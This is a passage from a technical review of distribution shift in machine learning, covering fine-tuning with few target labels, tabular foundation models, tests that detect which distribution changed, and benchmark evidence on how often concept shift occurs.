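Replacing only the last layer leaves few parameters to learn, but the earlier layers must already extract the features the new rule needs. A network trained on Camera A's photographs could adapt to Camera C this way if it has a feature for the warm cast, because the last layer only has to reverse how it uses that feature. If colour was enough for the original task and the network never learned to recognise furniture, a new last layer can't supply that feature. Updating the whole network can, but it may also fit the noise in a small sample. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that freezes the original weight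 matrices and trains an update with few parameters to add to each one.

*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on a network trained on intensive-care recordings such as heart signals. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The first column is for a new hospital with 32 positive and 32 negative patients per task, and the second is for another dataset with only one to six positive patients.

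| Part updated | AUROC, 64 patients | AUROC, one to six positive patients |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LoRA | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| Whole network | 0.655 | 0.560 |

With 64 patients, replacing only the last layer was clearly not enough. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning while training 197,000 parameters instead of 26.8 million. With only a handful of positive patients, all three methods performed almost equally poorly. The outcomes also differed from those in the source data, which made these tasks harder than adapting to a change in how the same outcome relates to the inputs.

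### Language-model embeddings and 32 target labels

The largest test of fine-tuning under changes in P(y|x) is in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). Zeng, Liu and colleagues used US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, whether they live at the same address as a year ago, and whether they have public health insurance. They trained models on one state and tested them on another, which gave 7,650 source-target pairs across the three tasks, and evaluated 261,000 model configurations from 22 algorithms.

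One study used a language model's general knowledge to try to make up for missing variables. The researchers wrote each table row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and the language model turned this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source rows, then fine-tuned it on 32 labelled target rows, leaving the language model unchanged. They used another 32 target labels to choose settings such as the learning rate.

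The next table covers only the pairs in which the best method beat the second best by more than one percentage point. It shows how often the embedding network was best, compared with methods that used the ordinary table columns.

| Task | Best without fine-tuning | Best after fine-tuning on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

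Embeddings alone helped on the first two tasks but not reliably on the third. On the 500 insurance pairs with the largest changes in P(y|x), a neural network trained on embeddings did worse than one trained on the ordinary columns. Fine-tuning the embedding-based network then raised its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 5.4 percentage points. This put it 2.2 points above XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Across all 2,550 insurance pairs, fine-tuning added only 1.2 points on average, so a few labels were most useful where P(y|x) had changed most.

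The fine-tuned network used 64 target labels, while XGBoost used 32, all for choosing settings. Some of the network's advantage over XGBoost may come from the extra labels.

Zeng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results. Updating only an embedding that described the target state also gave similar results, except on the insurance task, where it was several points worse. Adding economic information about each state from Wikipedia raised the fine-tuned network's score by 1.4 points on the insurance task but lowered it on the address task. They found no general way to tell in advance which information would help.

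All the shifts were between US states, and the tasks were similar. The study compared its method with an early version of TabPFN and with GPT-4o mini, so the results provide little evidence about current tabular models or language models.

### Target examples as context

TabPFN is a network pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. Given labelled rows and the rows to predict, it returns predictions in one pass without updating any parameters. Language models can work similarly if the prompt contains labelled examples. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that models like TabPFN now frequently rival or surpass decision-tree methods, but that their performance depends heavily on the number of examples in the context.

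That dependence is a reason to add source rows when target rows are scarce. Lin and Li (2026), in *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation*, warn that this can cause negative transfer, because such models treat the whole context as coming from one distribution. If the context contained the 260 infected people from the source and the 20 from the new town, without labels showing where each came from, the model would have no basis for giving more weight to the 20.

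Lin and Li use offset transfer to avoid mixing source and target labels. They fit two models with TabPFN. The first uses the source rows as its context, and the second uses the target rows, labelled with their residuals from the first model.

They also choose which source rows to include, because the context has limited room. The interface they used allows at most 100,000 table cells, which is 5,000 rows if there are 20 features. They favour source rows that are close to the inputs to be predicted and whose labels, averaged with those of their neighbours, agree with the predictions of a model trained on target data alone. In simulations and on two real datasets, this method improved on simpler ways of combining source and target data. The selection works less well when target labels are very scarce, because the target-only model used to judge the source rows is then unreliable. Newer models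 accept 50,000 rows or more, so space is less of a problem, but Lin and Li describe them as still highly sensitive to shift.

Another option is to pretrain the model on data that shifts over time. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic datasets generated from causal models in which the strength of some effects changes over time. A second causal model controls those changes, so the drift follows patterns that a network can learn. After pretraining, the user supplies dated, labelled rows from several past periods, and the model extrapolates to a later period.

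Across 18 datasets, eight of them synthetic, this method raised accuracy from 0.688 for the strongest baseline to 0.744, and AUROC from 0.786 to 0.832, without using labels from the later period. This is compatible with the impossibility results for concept shift because the method assumes that past data show how the drift will continue. The model therefore cannot predict the effect of an abrupt change, such as a hospital switching its laboratory reagent the day after the last training record.

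*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) mixes rows from up to four related environments in a single pretraining context. The environments differ by covariate shift, label shift, changes in P(x|y) or altered causal mechanisms, and the model isn't told which environment each row came from. TAFFY had the best average rank on six collections of classification datasets and five of regression datasets. Those are ordinary benchmarks, so the ranking doesn't show that the model can combine many source rows with a few target rows.

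### Choosing between models when labels are scarce

All of these methods have settings to choose, and labels used to choose them are not available for training. Small validation sets are also unreliable. Suppose that one model is right on 80% of target examples and another on 75%, and that on 15% of examples only one of the two is right. With 32 validation labels, a developer who breaks ties at random would pick the worse model nearly a quarter of the time. With 320, this would happen about 1% of the time.

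Zeng and colleagues tested how to divide 64 target labels. On the address and insurance tasks, fine-tuning on 32 and validating on the other 32 was clearly better than using all 64 to choose between models trained only on source data. On the income task, the difference was small. They did not look for the best split.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the labels, and the developer can then retrain the chosen model on all of them. But the choice still depends on the same few examples, and the more models the developer compares, the more likely one is to look good by luck. Du and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the number of validation labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If a model that ignores the source is among the candidates, the selected model's regret is then at most a constant factor worse than that model's, though that constant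 could still matter a great deal with 32 labels.

For a rare outcome, the number of positive cases matters more than the total. Wang and colleagues found that picking the method with the best cross-validation score could do worse than always using one fixed method. Their own system starts from a default and moves away from it only as the evidence improves:

prediction = ρ · (weighted average of methods) + (1 − ρ) · (default method)

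The value of ρ, between 0 and 1, depends on the number of positive patients, how often the weighted average beats the default in resamples of the patients, and whether a method's advantage survives removing any one positive patient. In a test on one task, the system always kept the default when there was only one positive patient. With four or more, it outperformed both fixed methods in the comparison.

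On the 64-patient tasks, the system reached an average AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. On the dataset with one to six positive patients, Wang and colleagues report 0.877, while no other method exceeded 0.585. The 0.877 is hard to accept at face value because they used both datasets while developing the system, and in a separate analysis of the second dataset, the best of 16 combinations of network and last layer reached only 0.626. There is still a case for keeping a default without that figure, because a ranking based on a few positive patients can change when one of them is removed.

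## Finding out which shift has occurred

Every method for adapting a model makes assumptions about the shift, so a developer needs to find out whether anything has changed, which factor has changed, and how much of the lost accuracy each change explains. Unlabelled inputs can show only that the inputs have changed. Finding out more requires target labels, though usually far fewer than training a new model would.

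### Has anything changed?

A two-sample test checks whether two samples plausibly came from the same distribution. Suppose that 26 of 100 people in the source sample have the disease marker, compared with 12 of 100 in the target sample. A permutation test pools the 200 records, shuffles the "source" and "target" tags many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least 14 people. This happens in about 2% of shuffles, and that share is the p-value. If a developer raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, the test will give a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the distribution has not changed. In the screening programme, where the true share falls from 26% to 11.6%, the test would raise an alarm about 70% of the time with samples of this size.

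Images have thousands of inputs, so most methods first reduce each image to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They simulated shifts, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. They then tested samples of 10 to 10,000 target images against source images. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

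| What the test compares | 20 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's predicted class probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The model's final decisions | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a classifier trained to tell source from target | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used the class probabilities from the developer's existing model. It tested each class's probability separately and, with ten classes, raised an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 0.5%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5%. The theory behind it assumes label shift, but it also worked for many other shifts. The source-versus-target classifier did badly with few images because it had to use half of them for training.

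The size of the shift mattered even more than the method. With the best method, 20 images were enough to detect about half of the large shifts, but detecting about half of the small ones took 10,000.

An alarm doesn't mean the model has become less accurate. In one experiment, the source and target contained photographs of the same objects from opposite sides. The test correctly found a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The tests even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, because the sixes in the two sets have slightly different shapes. With enough data, a test of exact equality detects differences too small to matter. With a million people in each sample, a change in the share with the marker from 26.0% to 26.2% would usually raise an alarm.

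Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that the source-versus-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Because the method selects unusual images, accuracy on them may be lower than on the target as a whole.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests for shift without labels by training extra classifiers to agree with the deployed model on source data but disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. If they can disagree much more often on target inputs than on fresh source inputs, the source data don't determine the right predictions for the target inputs. The paper states that covariate shift is the only type of shift that can be identified without labels, but unlabelled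 data can reveal only a change in the inputs, which label shift also produces. In the screening programme, the fall to 11.6% is label shift, and an input test can't distinguish it from covariate shift. Such a test also can't detect the preventive treatment, because the share with the marker stays at 26%.

### Which factor changed?

With some labelled target data, a developer can test each factor separately. DetectShift, which Maia Polo and colleagues based on their KL identity, tests whether the joint distribution P(x, y), P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) have each stayed the same. The next table gives the KL divergence for each factor in the disease marker examples.

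| Change | P(x) | P(y\|x) | P(y) | P(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (infection spreads) | 0.256 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| Label shift (screening programme) | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Concept shift, X→Y (preventive treatment) | 0 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| Concept shift, Y→X (new reagent) | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.123 |

Each row has one zero, in a different column each time, so the factor that stayed the same identifies the type of shift. Testing only P(x) and P(y|x) would not distinguish the screening programme from the new reagent, because their values in those two columns are almost the same.

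DetectShift estimates the divergences for P(x), P(y) and the joint distribution by training classifiers to tell source examples from target examples. It finds the other two by subtraction. For example, the divergence for P(y|x) is the joint divergence minus the one for P(x). It then calculates a p-value for each:

- For the joint distribution, P(x) and P(y), it shuffles the source and target tags among all the examples.
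- For P(x|y), it shuffles the tags only among examples with the same label.
- For P(y|x), it can't usually shuffle among examples with the same input, because no two inputs are identical. It instead fits a model of y given x, replaces each target label with a random draw from that model, and checks whether the real labels give a larger divergence than the simulated ones.

The shuffling tests keep the false alarm rate below the chosen level when y takes a limited number of values. The P(y|x) test does this only approximately, because a poor model of y given x can cause an alarm when nothing has changed. The increase in the false alarm rate is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the simulated and true labels for the whole test sample. This bound weakens as the sample grows.

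Maia Polo and colleagues gradually mixed a second set of handwritten digits, USPS, into MNIST. Their tests found changes in P(x) and P(x|y) but not in P(y) or P(y|x), which suggested covariate shift, and reweighting improved the predictions. They also analysed credit records of Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, where the outcome was a late debt payment in the following three months. From February 2020, when that three-month period began to include the pandemic, changes in P(y) and P(y|x) made up more of the total shift. The researchers suggest that relief measures by banks may be the reason, but the tests can't confirm this.

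Failing to find a change in P(y|x) is weak evidence that it has stayed the same. If the risk for infected people fell from 69% to 60%, a developer would need to label about 200 infected people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they knew the source risk exactly. If they sampled at random, they would need to label nearly 800 people to include that many who were infected.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, describes a simpler way to measure the change in P(y|x). A developer trains two classifiers to tell source examples from target examples. One sees only x and the other sees both x and y. The measure, called CJSD, is the difference between their average log losses on held-out data:

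CJSD = loss using x − loss using x and y

If P(y|x) is the same in both datasets, then once x is known, y gives no further information about which dataset an example came from. The difference in loss is therefore zero under covariate shift, however large the shift. In the preventive treatment example, predicting the dataset from x alone is no better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 when the two samples are the same size. Adding y lowers the loss by about 0.02, because an infected person who is healthy probably comes from the target dataset.

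Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets with artificial shifts. Only CJSD and a measure that compares nearest neighbours separated concept shifts from covariate shifts perfectly. In further tests, the nearest-neighbour measure deteriorated at 64 inputs, while CJSD still worked with 256 inputs after Oda switched to a stronger type of classifier. CJSD also detected a simulated change in labelling guidelines, which swapped two easily confused classes in part of a dataset and left the inputs unchanged.

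A poor first classifier can create a false signal. In one of Oda's examples, the first classifier was too simple to capture how the inputs had changed, and y happened to carry the same information, so CJSD was positive under pure covariate shift. The false signal can't exceed the first classifier's excess loss, and it disappeared when Oda used more flexible classifiers.

CJSD also counts label shift as a change in P(y|x). CJSD would be about 0.03 for the screening programme, higher than for the preventive treatment. A developer who suspects label shift could reverse the roles of x and y, comparing a classifier that uses only y with one that uses both. In the screening programme, the two classifiers perform equally well.

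### How much of the lost accuracy does each change explain?

A large change in a distribution may hardly affect a particular model, so it is more useful to divide up the model's loss of accuracy by type of shift. DISDE, a method by Cai and colleagues, does this. It needs enough labelled target data to evaluate the model, but not enough to train a new one.

Write r_P(x) for the model's error rate at input x in the source and r_Q(x) for its error rate at x in the target. These are comparable only at inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that favours inputs common to both:

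S(x) ∝ P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

They then move from source to target in three steps and record how much the average error changes at each one:

1. Change the inputs from P to S, with the error rates r_P. An increase means that the target has more of the difficult inputs that were already common in the source.
2. Keep the inputs at S and change the error rates from r_P to r_Q. This is the part due to the change in P(y|x).
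3. Change the inputs from S to Q, with the error rates r_Q. An increase means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

In the example where the infection spreads and people also get the preventive treatment, the error of the rule y = x rises from 10% to 43.1%. The infected make up 26% of the source, 60% of the target and 41% of S. The three steps add 4.2, 16.1 and 12.7 percentage points to the error.

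To estimate the two averages over S, a developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The developer then weights each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source, after correcting for any difference in sample size. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these weights can't exceed 1, so a few examples can't dominate the estimate in the same way.

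Cai and colleagues applied the method to models that predict whether people have a job and models that classify land use from satellite images. The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Source and target | Step 1: harder common inputs | Step 2: change in P(y\|x) | Step 3: inputs rare in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
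| Employment, too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, and most of the drop came from a change in P(y|x). Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so this is the same kind of concept shift as in the vaccination example. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In practice, a developer would have to work out which variable was missing, because the decomposition shows only that P(y|x) changed.

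The two age examples needed different remedies. When the training data included nobody over 25, collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were under-represented, reweighting raised it from 69% to 80%.

For the satellite images, the researchers compared the distributions of the networks' internal features instead of the raw inputs. Matching the features with DANN reduced the losses in steps 1 and 3. But the relation between the features and the labels became less stable, and the model did no better on the target than one trained in the ordinary way. Zhao and colleagues had described this danger in theory.

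When both factors change, the share of the loss that each explains depends on the method. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, change all the inputs from P to Q first and then change P(y|x). In the example with the infection and the treatment, this order attributes 23.5 of the 33.1 points to P(y|x), while the reverse order attributes 10.2 and DISDE attributes 16.1. The results differ because the treatment makes the rule fail for infected people, who are more common in the target. None of these results is wrong, but a statement such as "half of the loss came from concept shift" means little unless it includes the method.

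The decomposition also depends on whether the developer conditions on x or y. In the screening example, conditioning on x attributes part of the effect of label shift to the Y|X term, while conditioning on y avoids this. For the new reagent, conditioning on y correctly attributes the whole 16-point rise in error to a change in P(x|y). Conditioning on x attributes 9.2 points to P(y|x) and 6.8 points to the inputs, although the population being tested is the same.

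DISDE is also limited to comparing two distributions at a time. It works only for measures that average over individual examples, which excludes the F1 score, and it requires some overlap between the source and target inputs.

### Which people are affected most?

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one subgroup. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than the developer will tolerate. It runs separate tests for losses due to changed inputs and to changed P(y|x). To avoid choosing a subgroup that looks bad only by chance, it finds a candidate in one part of the data and tests it in another.

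If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, a second stage checks whether a change involving only one variable, or a small set of them, could explain the losses. Here the null hypothesis is that the explanation is adequate, and SHIFT flags every explanation that the test does not reject. With few target labels, it may therefore flag many wrong explanations.

Singh and colleagues took a model that predicted readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it to a hospital that mostly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT linked both kinds of change to the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently, a problem that new labels or a new model would not have addressed. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found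 a significant loss due to changed inputs.

When a health insurance model from Nebraska was applied to Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half of the people. Updating the model only for that subgroup, using the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, gave an overall AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everyone. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this is only weak evidence that targeted updates are better.

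### When the source and target inputs do not overlap

A change in P(y|x) is usually measured by the average gap between P(y|x) and Q(y|x) over the target inputs. Chen and Xia show that this measure is arbitrary whenever some target inputs lie outside the source's support, because the source data are consistent with any value of P(y|x) there.

The repair is to compare P(y|x) at each source input with Q(y|x) at nearby target inputs, instead of at the same input. The pairs come from optimal transport, which moves probability from the source inputs to the target inputs over the least total distance. A small penalty makes the best set of pairs unique. For a yes-or-no outcome, the measure is the average gap between P(y=1|x) at the source input and Q(y=1|x) at the paired target input. It is always defined, even when the source and target inputs don't overlap.

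However, this measure can be positive under pure covariate shift. When the infection spreads from 26% to 60% of people, 34% of the source population are uninfected people whose partners are infected. The uninfected people's risk is 2.7% and their partners' is 69%, so the measure is about 23 points, even though infection is as dangerous as before. The measure is only 10 points for the preventive treatment, which is a real concept shift. The problem is smaller when the inputs are closely spaced and the risk changes little between partners.

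Chen and Xia's estimator compares individual labels instead of probabilities, which adds a further upward bias when outcomes are noisy. In the marker example, the estimate would be about 15 points even if nothing had changed, because two infected people often have different outcomes. Chen and Xia prove a bound on this bias, which disappears if x completely determines y.

These weaknesses matter less for their main purpose, bounding a model's target error by its source error plus multiples of the two measured shifts. They tested the bound on data from a competition to predict enzyme stability, using 60 enzyme families as the source and each of the other 120 as a target. The bound was mostly just above the actual error, and it attributed much of the error to concept shift. On a harder image task the bound was much looser, but it still rose and fell with the error.

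Unlike optimal transport, CJSD is zero wherever the inputs do not overlap, so it never counts distance between inputs as concept shift, but it can miss a real change completely. Oda therefore advises against drawing any conclusion from a low CJSD if the first classifier can easily separate the two sets of inputs. In that case, the developer needs labels from both settings for similar inputs, or outside knowledge of how the outcome varies between them.

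### Estimating target error with few or no labels

Sometimes a developer only needs to know the model's current error rate. Garg and colleagues proved that any estimate of it from unlabelled data depends on an assumption about what stayed the same. Suppose 42% of people in the target have the marker. The error of y = x is 14.5% if this is covariate shift, still 10% if it is label shift, and 26% if the laboratory has switched to the new reagent.

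The safest estimate of a model's error on the target data is its average error on a random sample of labelled target examples, because this needs no assumption about the shift. However, the estimate is noisy when the sample is small. With 100 labels and a true error of 20%, its standard error is 4 percentage points.

Qiu and colleagues reduce the noise by combining these labels with source data. Under covariate shift, the model's error rate at each input is the same in both populations, so the source labels help to estimate it. The target data are used to estimate how common each input is. Suppose a developer has labels for 1,000 people from the source and 100 from the town where 60% are infected. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, the same as an estimate from roughly 360 target labels alone.

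In the X→Y form of concept shift, inputs have the same distribution in both datasets but the error rates differ. The developer must estimate the error rates from the target labels, but can use both datasets to estimate how common each input is. Using both datasets this way lowers the standard error for the preventive treatment from 4.0 to about 2.9 points.

With realistic inputs, the method for covariate shift needs a classifier that distinguishes source data from target data and a model of how the loss depends on x. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either one is accurate. Under the X→Y form of concept shift, a poor model of the loss doesn't bias the estimate in large samples, but it makes the estimate less precise.

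If the developer assumes the wrong type of shift, the combined estimate can be precise but wrong. Suppose the developer assumes covariate shift in the town with the preventive treatment. Among infected people, the 260 source labels outweigh the 26 from the town, so the estimated error is about 11%, but the true error is 20.2%. Qiu and colleagues propose a test that compares the combined estimate with the one from target labels alone. A difference too large to be chance means the assumption is wrong. In this example, the test would detect the mistake in more than nine samples out of ten with 100 target labels.

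Smaller violations are much harder to detect. If the risk for infected people had fallen only from 69% to 60%, the true error would be 12.4% and the combined estimate would average about 10.2%. The test would detect this violation in only about one in eight samples.

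## How common each type is in measured data

To find out how often each type of shift occurs, researchers have to run such a diagnosis on many real pairs of datasets, with labels on both sides. The main attempt is WhyShift, a testbed that Liu and colleagues built from five tabular datasets, three drawn from US census surveys and two from traffic records. They evaluated 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. For each source and target, they used DISDE to divide the loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in P(y|x). Here are their seven main examples:

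| Source and target | Task | Loss in points | Share due to P(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Same address as a year ago | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
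| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how well a method's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target, which becomes important below.

The first and last rows use the same income data and show similar losses, but for opposite reasons. For the last row, Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the source sample and 20% of the target sample from people aged 25 or under. Age is one of the model's inputs, so changing the mix of ages can't change P(y|x). State is not an input, so in the first row, any difference in Puerto Rico that the inputs don't capture appears as a change in P(y|x).

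How common each type is therefore depends partly on how researchers divide the data into source and target. Liu and colleagues also calculated the relative regret in five popular benchmark settings that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. Relative regret is the model's target error divided by the lowest achievable error, minus one. (For the cameras in the first section, it is zero for Camera B and 133% for Camera C.) The relative regret was small in all five settings, so someone studying only these benchmarks would conclude that P(y|x) hardly ever changes.

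### Counting the large losses

The most quoted result from WhyShift is that 80% of 169 source–target pairs lost accuracy mainly because P(y|x) changed. The paper reports that all 169 pairs lost more than 8 percentage points, and that the change in P(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of them and over 60% in 70.2%.

These numbers are inconsistent. The 80% and the 87.2% seem to measure the same thing. Neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number of pairs, so those two percentages must refer to some other total (82 and 66 pairs out of 94 would fit). The paper also gives 169 as the number of possible pairs in its seven main settings, regardless of their loss. In an August 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extended the testbed to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and Y|X shifts were still the most common kind.

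The documentation for the *WhyShift* software package gives a more detailed count, covering 22 combinations of a dataset and a source. For each one, it lists the number of targets on which XGBoost lost more than 5 points and how many of those losses came mostly from one kind of shift. The next table adds these up, leaving out two artificial shifts and the accident data from California, for which the documentation lists 31 such targets although there are only 13 test states.

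| Data | Pairs that lost over 5 points | Mostly due to P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 69 | 67 |
| Same address, between states | 99 | 84 |
| Public insurance, between states | 115 | 104 |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 5 | 4 |
| Road accidents, between states | 25 | 12 |
| Public insurance, between years | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 317 | 271 |

The total is 85%, close to the published figures. But 283 of the 317 pairs come from moving census models between US states and Puerto Rico. These 283 pairs are far from independent because the same 51 places recur as targets, so one place with an unusual economy can be counted up to twelve times. On the accident data, the two kinds of shift were about equally common.

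In all four comparisons between years, most of the loss came from changes in the inputs. This result matters despite the small sample because many deployed models stay in one place while time passes. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites the developers of TabReD, a newer benchmark, who argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal and that developers should test on later data than they train on. Four pairs from one insurance task can't show what usually happens over time, though, and in the Brazilian credit records described earlier, changes in P(y|x) made up more of the shift once the pandemic began. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a customer churn model whose accuracy fell substantially when covariate and concept shift happened together.

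Both WhyShift counts also include only source-target pairs with large losses. The twelve census sources in the table form 600 possible pairs, and XGBoost lost 5 points or less on more than half of them. A developer can therefore use the counts to judge what probably caused a large loss, but they are a poor estimate of how often P(y|x) changes in general.

A follow-up by Zeng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by applying DISDE to all 7,650 of their pairs of states, without first selecting those with large losses. They concluded that the shifts were mainly Y|X shifts. However, their charts show only the 500 pairs in each task with the largest losses from P(y|x), where Y|X shifts would dominate anyway.

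### Label shift, concept shift or a missing variable

DISDE counts part of label shift as a change in P(y|x), so some of these Y|X shifts may be label shifts that a developer could correct without target labels. Class proportions differ between the places in the income data, where 41% of people in California earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. Predicting $50,000 or less for everyone would be right for 89% of people in the Puerto Rico data, while the model trained on California data was right for only about 72%.

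Even so, the new class proportions alone are very unlikely to explain that loss. Under pure label shift, the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners would each stay the same. For its overall accuracy to fall from about 81% to 72%, it would need to have correctly classified almost every high earner in California and misclassified nearly a third of everyone else. A model trained for accuracy in California is unlikely to have such uneven error rates.

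Liu and colleagues found that a missing variable, English proficiency, explained the loss better. They fitted one model to each place and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs tend to need communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added English proficiency from the same census survey to the inputs. This cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1.

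This is strong evidence for a missing variable in that one case. The same variable made no significant difference when the researchers moved the models from California to South Dakota, so each pair of places may need its own explanation. They also added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data. All five standard methods they tested did better when the 250 came from the group they had identified than when they chose them at random from the whole population.

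Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounders, which are missing variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome, are widespread in tabular benchmarks. If a confounder becomes more or less common, P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) can all change at once, as they did with the unrecorded gene variant in the disease example. There may then be no good answer to whether the shift is "really" covariate, label or concept shift, because a single cause produced all the changes.

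A hidden confounder can make a model learn the reverse of the true relation. Suppose that within every hospital, patients who get a higher dose of a drug are more likely to recover, but hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses. In the pooled data, higher doses can then go with lower recovery rates. A model with dose as its only input would predict that patients on higher doses are less likely to recover, which is wrong within every hospital.

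Reddy and colleagues simulated a relation of this kind. Ordinary linear regression, IRM and group DRO all got its direction wrong. The regression got the direction right once it included summary statistics for each environment, such as the average and spread of its inputs. Adding a variable related to the confounder improved the predictions further.

They use this to explain why Nastl and Hardt found, on 16 tabular datasets, that models using every available input did better on both source and target than models restricted to the causes of the outcome. An input that doesn't cause the outcome may still carry information about the confounder. This explanation seems plausible, but it also means the advantage could disappear in a new place where that input relates to the confounder differently.

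### Does the best model on the source stay the best?

In image recognition, models that are more accurate on the source data are usually more accurate on the target data too. When researchers plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many models, the points fall close to a straight line, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". Developers can expect to lose some accuracy on the target, but they can still choose a model by its accuracy on the source data.

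The infection example shows how a change in P(y|x) can break this pattern. In the source, the rule y = x is 90% accurate and calling everybody healthy is 80% accurate. After the infection spreads, the accuracies are 80.5% and 57.4%, so y = x is still the better rule. After the preventive treatment, they are 79.8% and 90.2%, so a developer who relied on source accuracy would have chosen the worse rule. Covariate shift can also change which model is more accurate, if one model's high source score comes from inputs that are rare in the target.

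Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods, with about 200 configurations of each, and measured how closely accuracy on the new population followed a linear relationship with accuracy on the original one. R² was 0.84 for the shift from younger to older Californians and 0.19 for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. In slides on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong contrasts the tabular results with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concludes that the two accuracies are correlated only when changes in the inputs dominate.

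That claim is slightly too strong. R² was 0.51 for the taxi data, where changes in P(y|x) accounted for the whole loss, but only 0.04 for the accident data, where they accounted for 60%. The linear relationship was clear in the two examples where changes in the inputs dominated, and ranged from absent to moderate in the other five.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 prediction tasks from areas such as health care, finance and education. Across these tasks and 19 methods, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, which Gardner and colleagues describe as a strong linear trend. This result seems at first to contradict WhyShift.

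The two findings are compatible because the trend in TableShift combines all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both the source and the target, and this alone would produce a high correlation between source and target accuracy. Within a single task, which is what Liu and colleagues measured, source accuracy could still be a poor guide to the best model.

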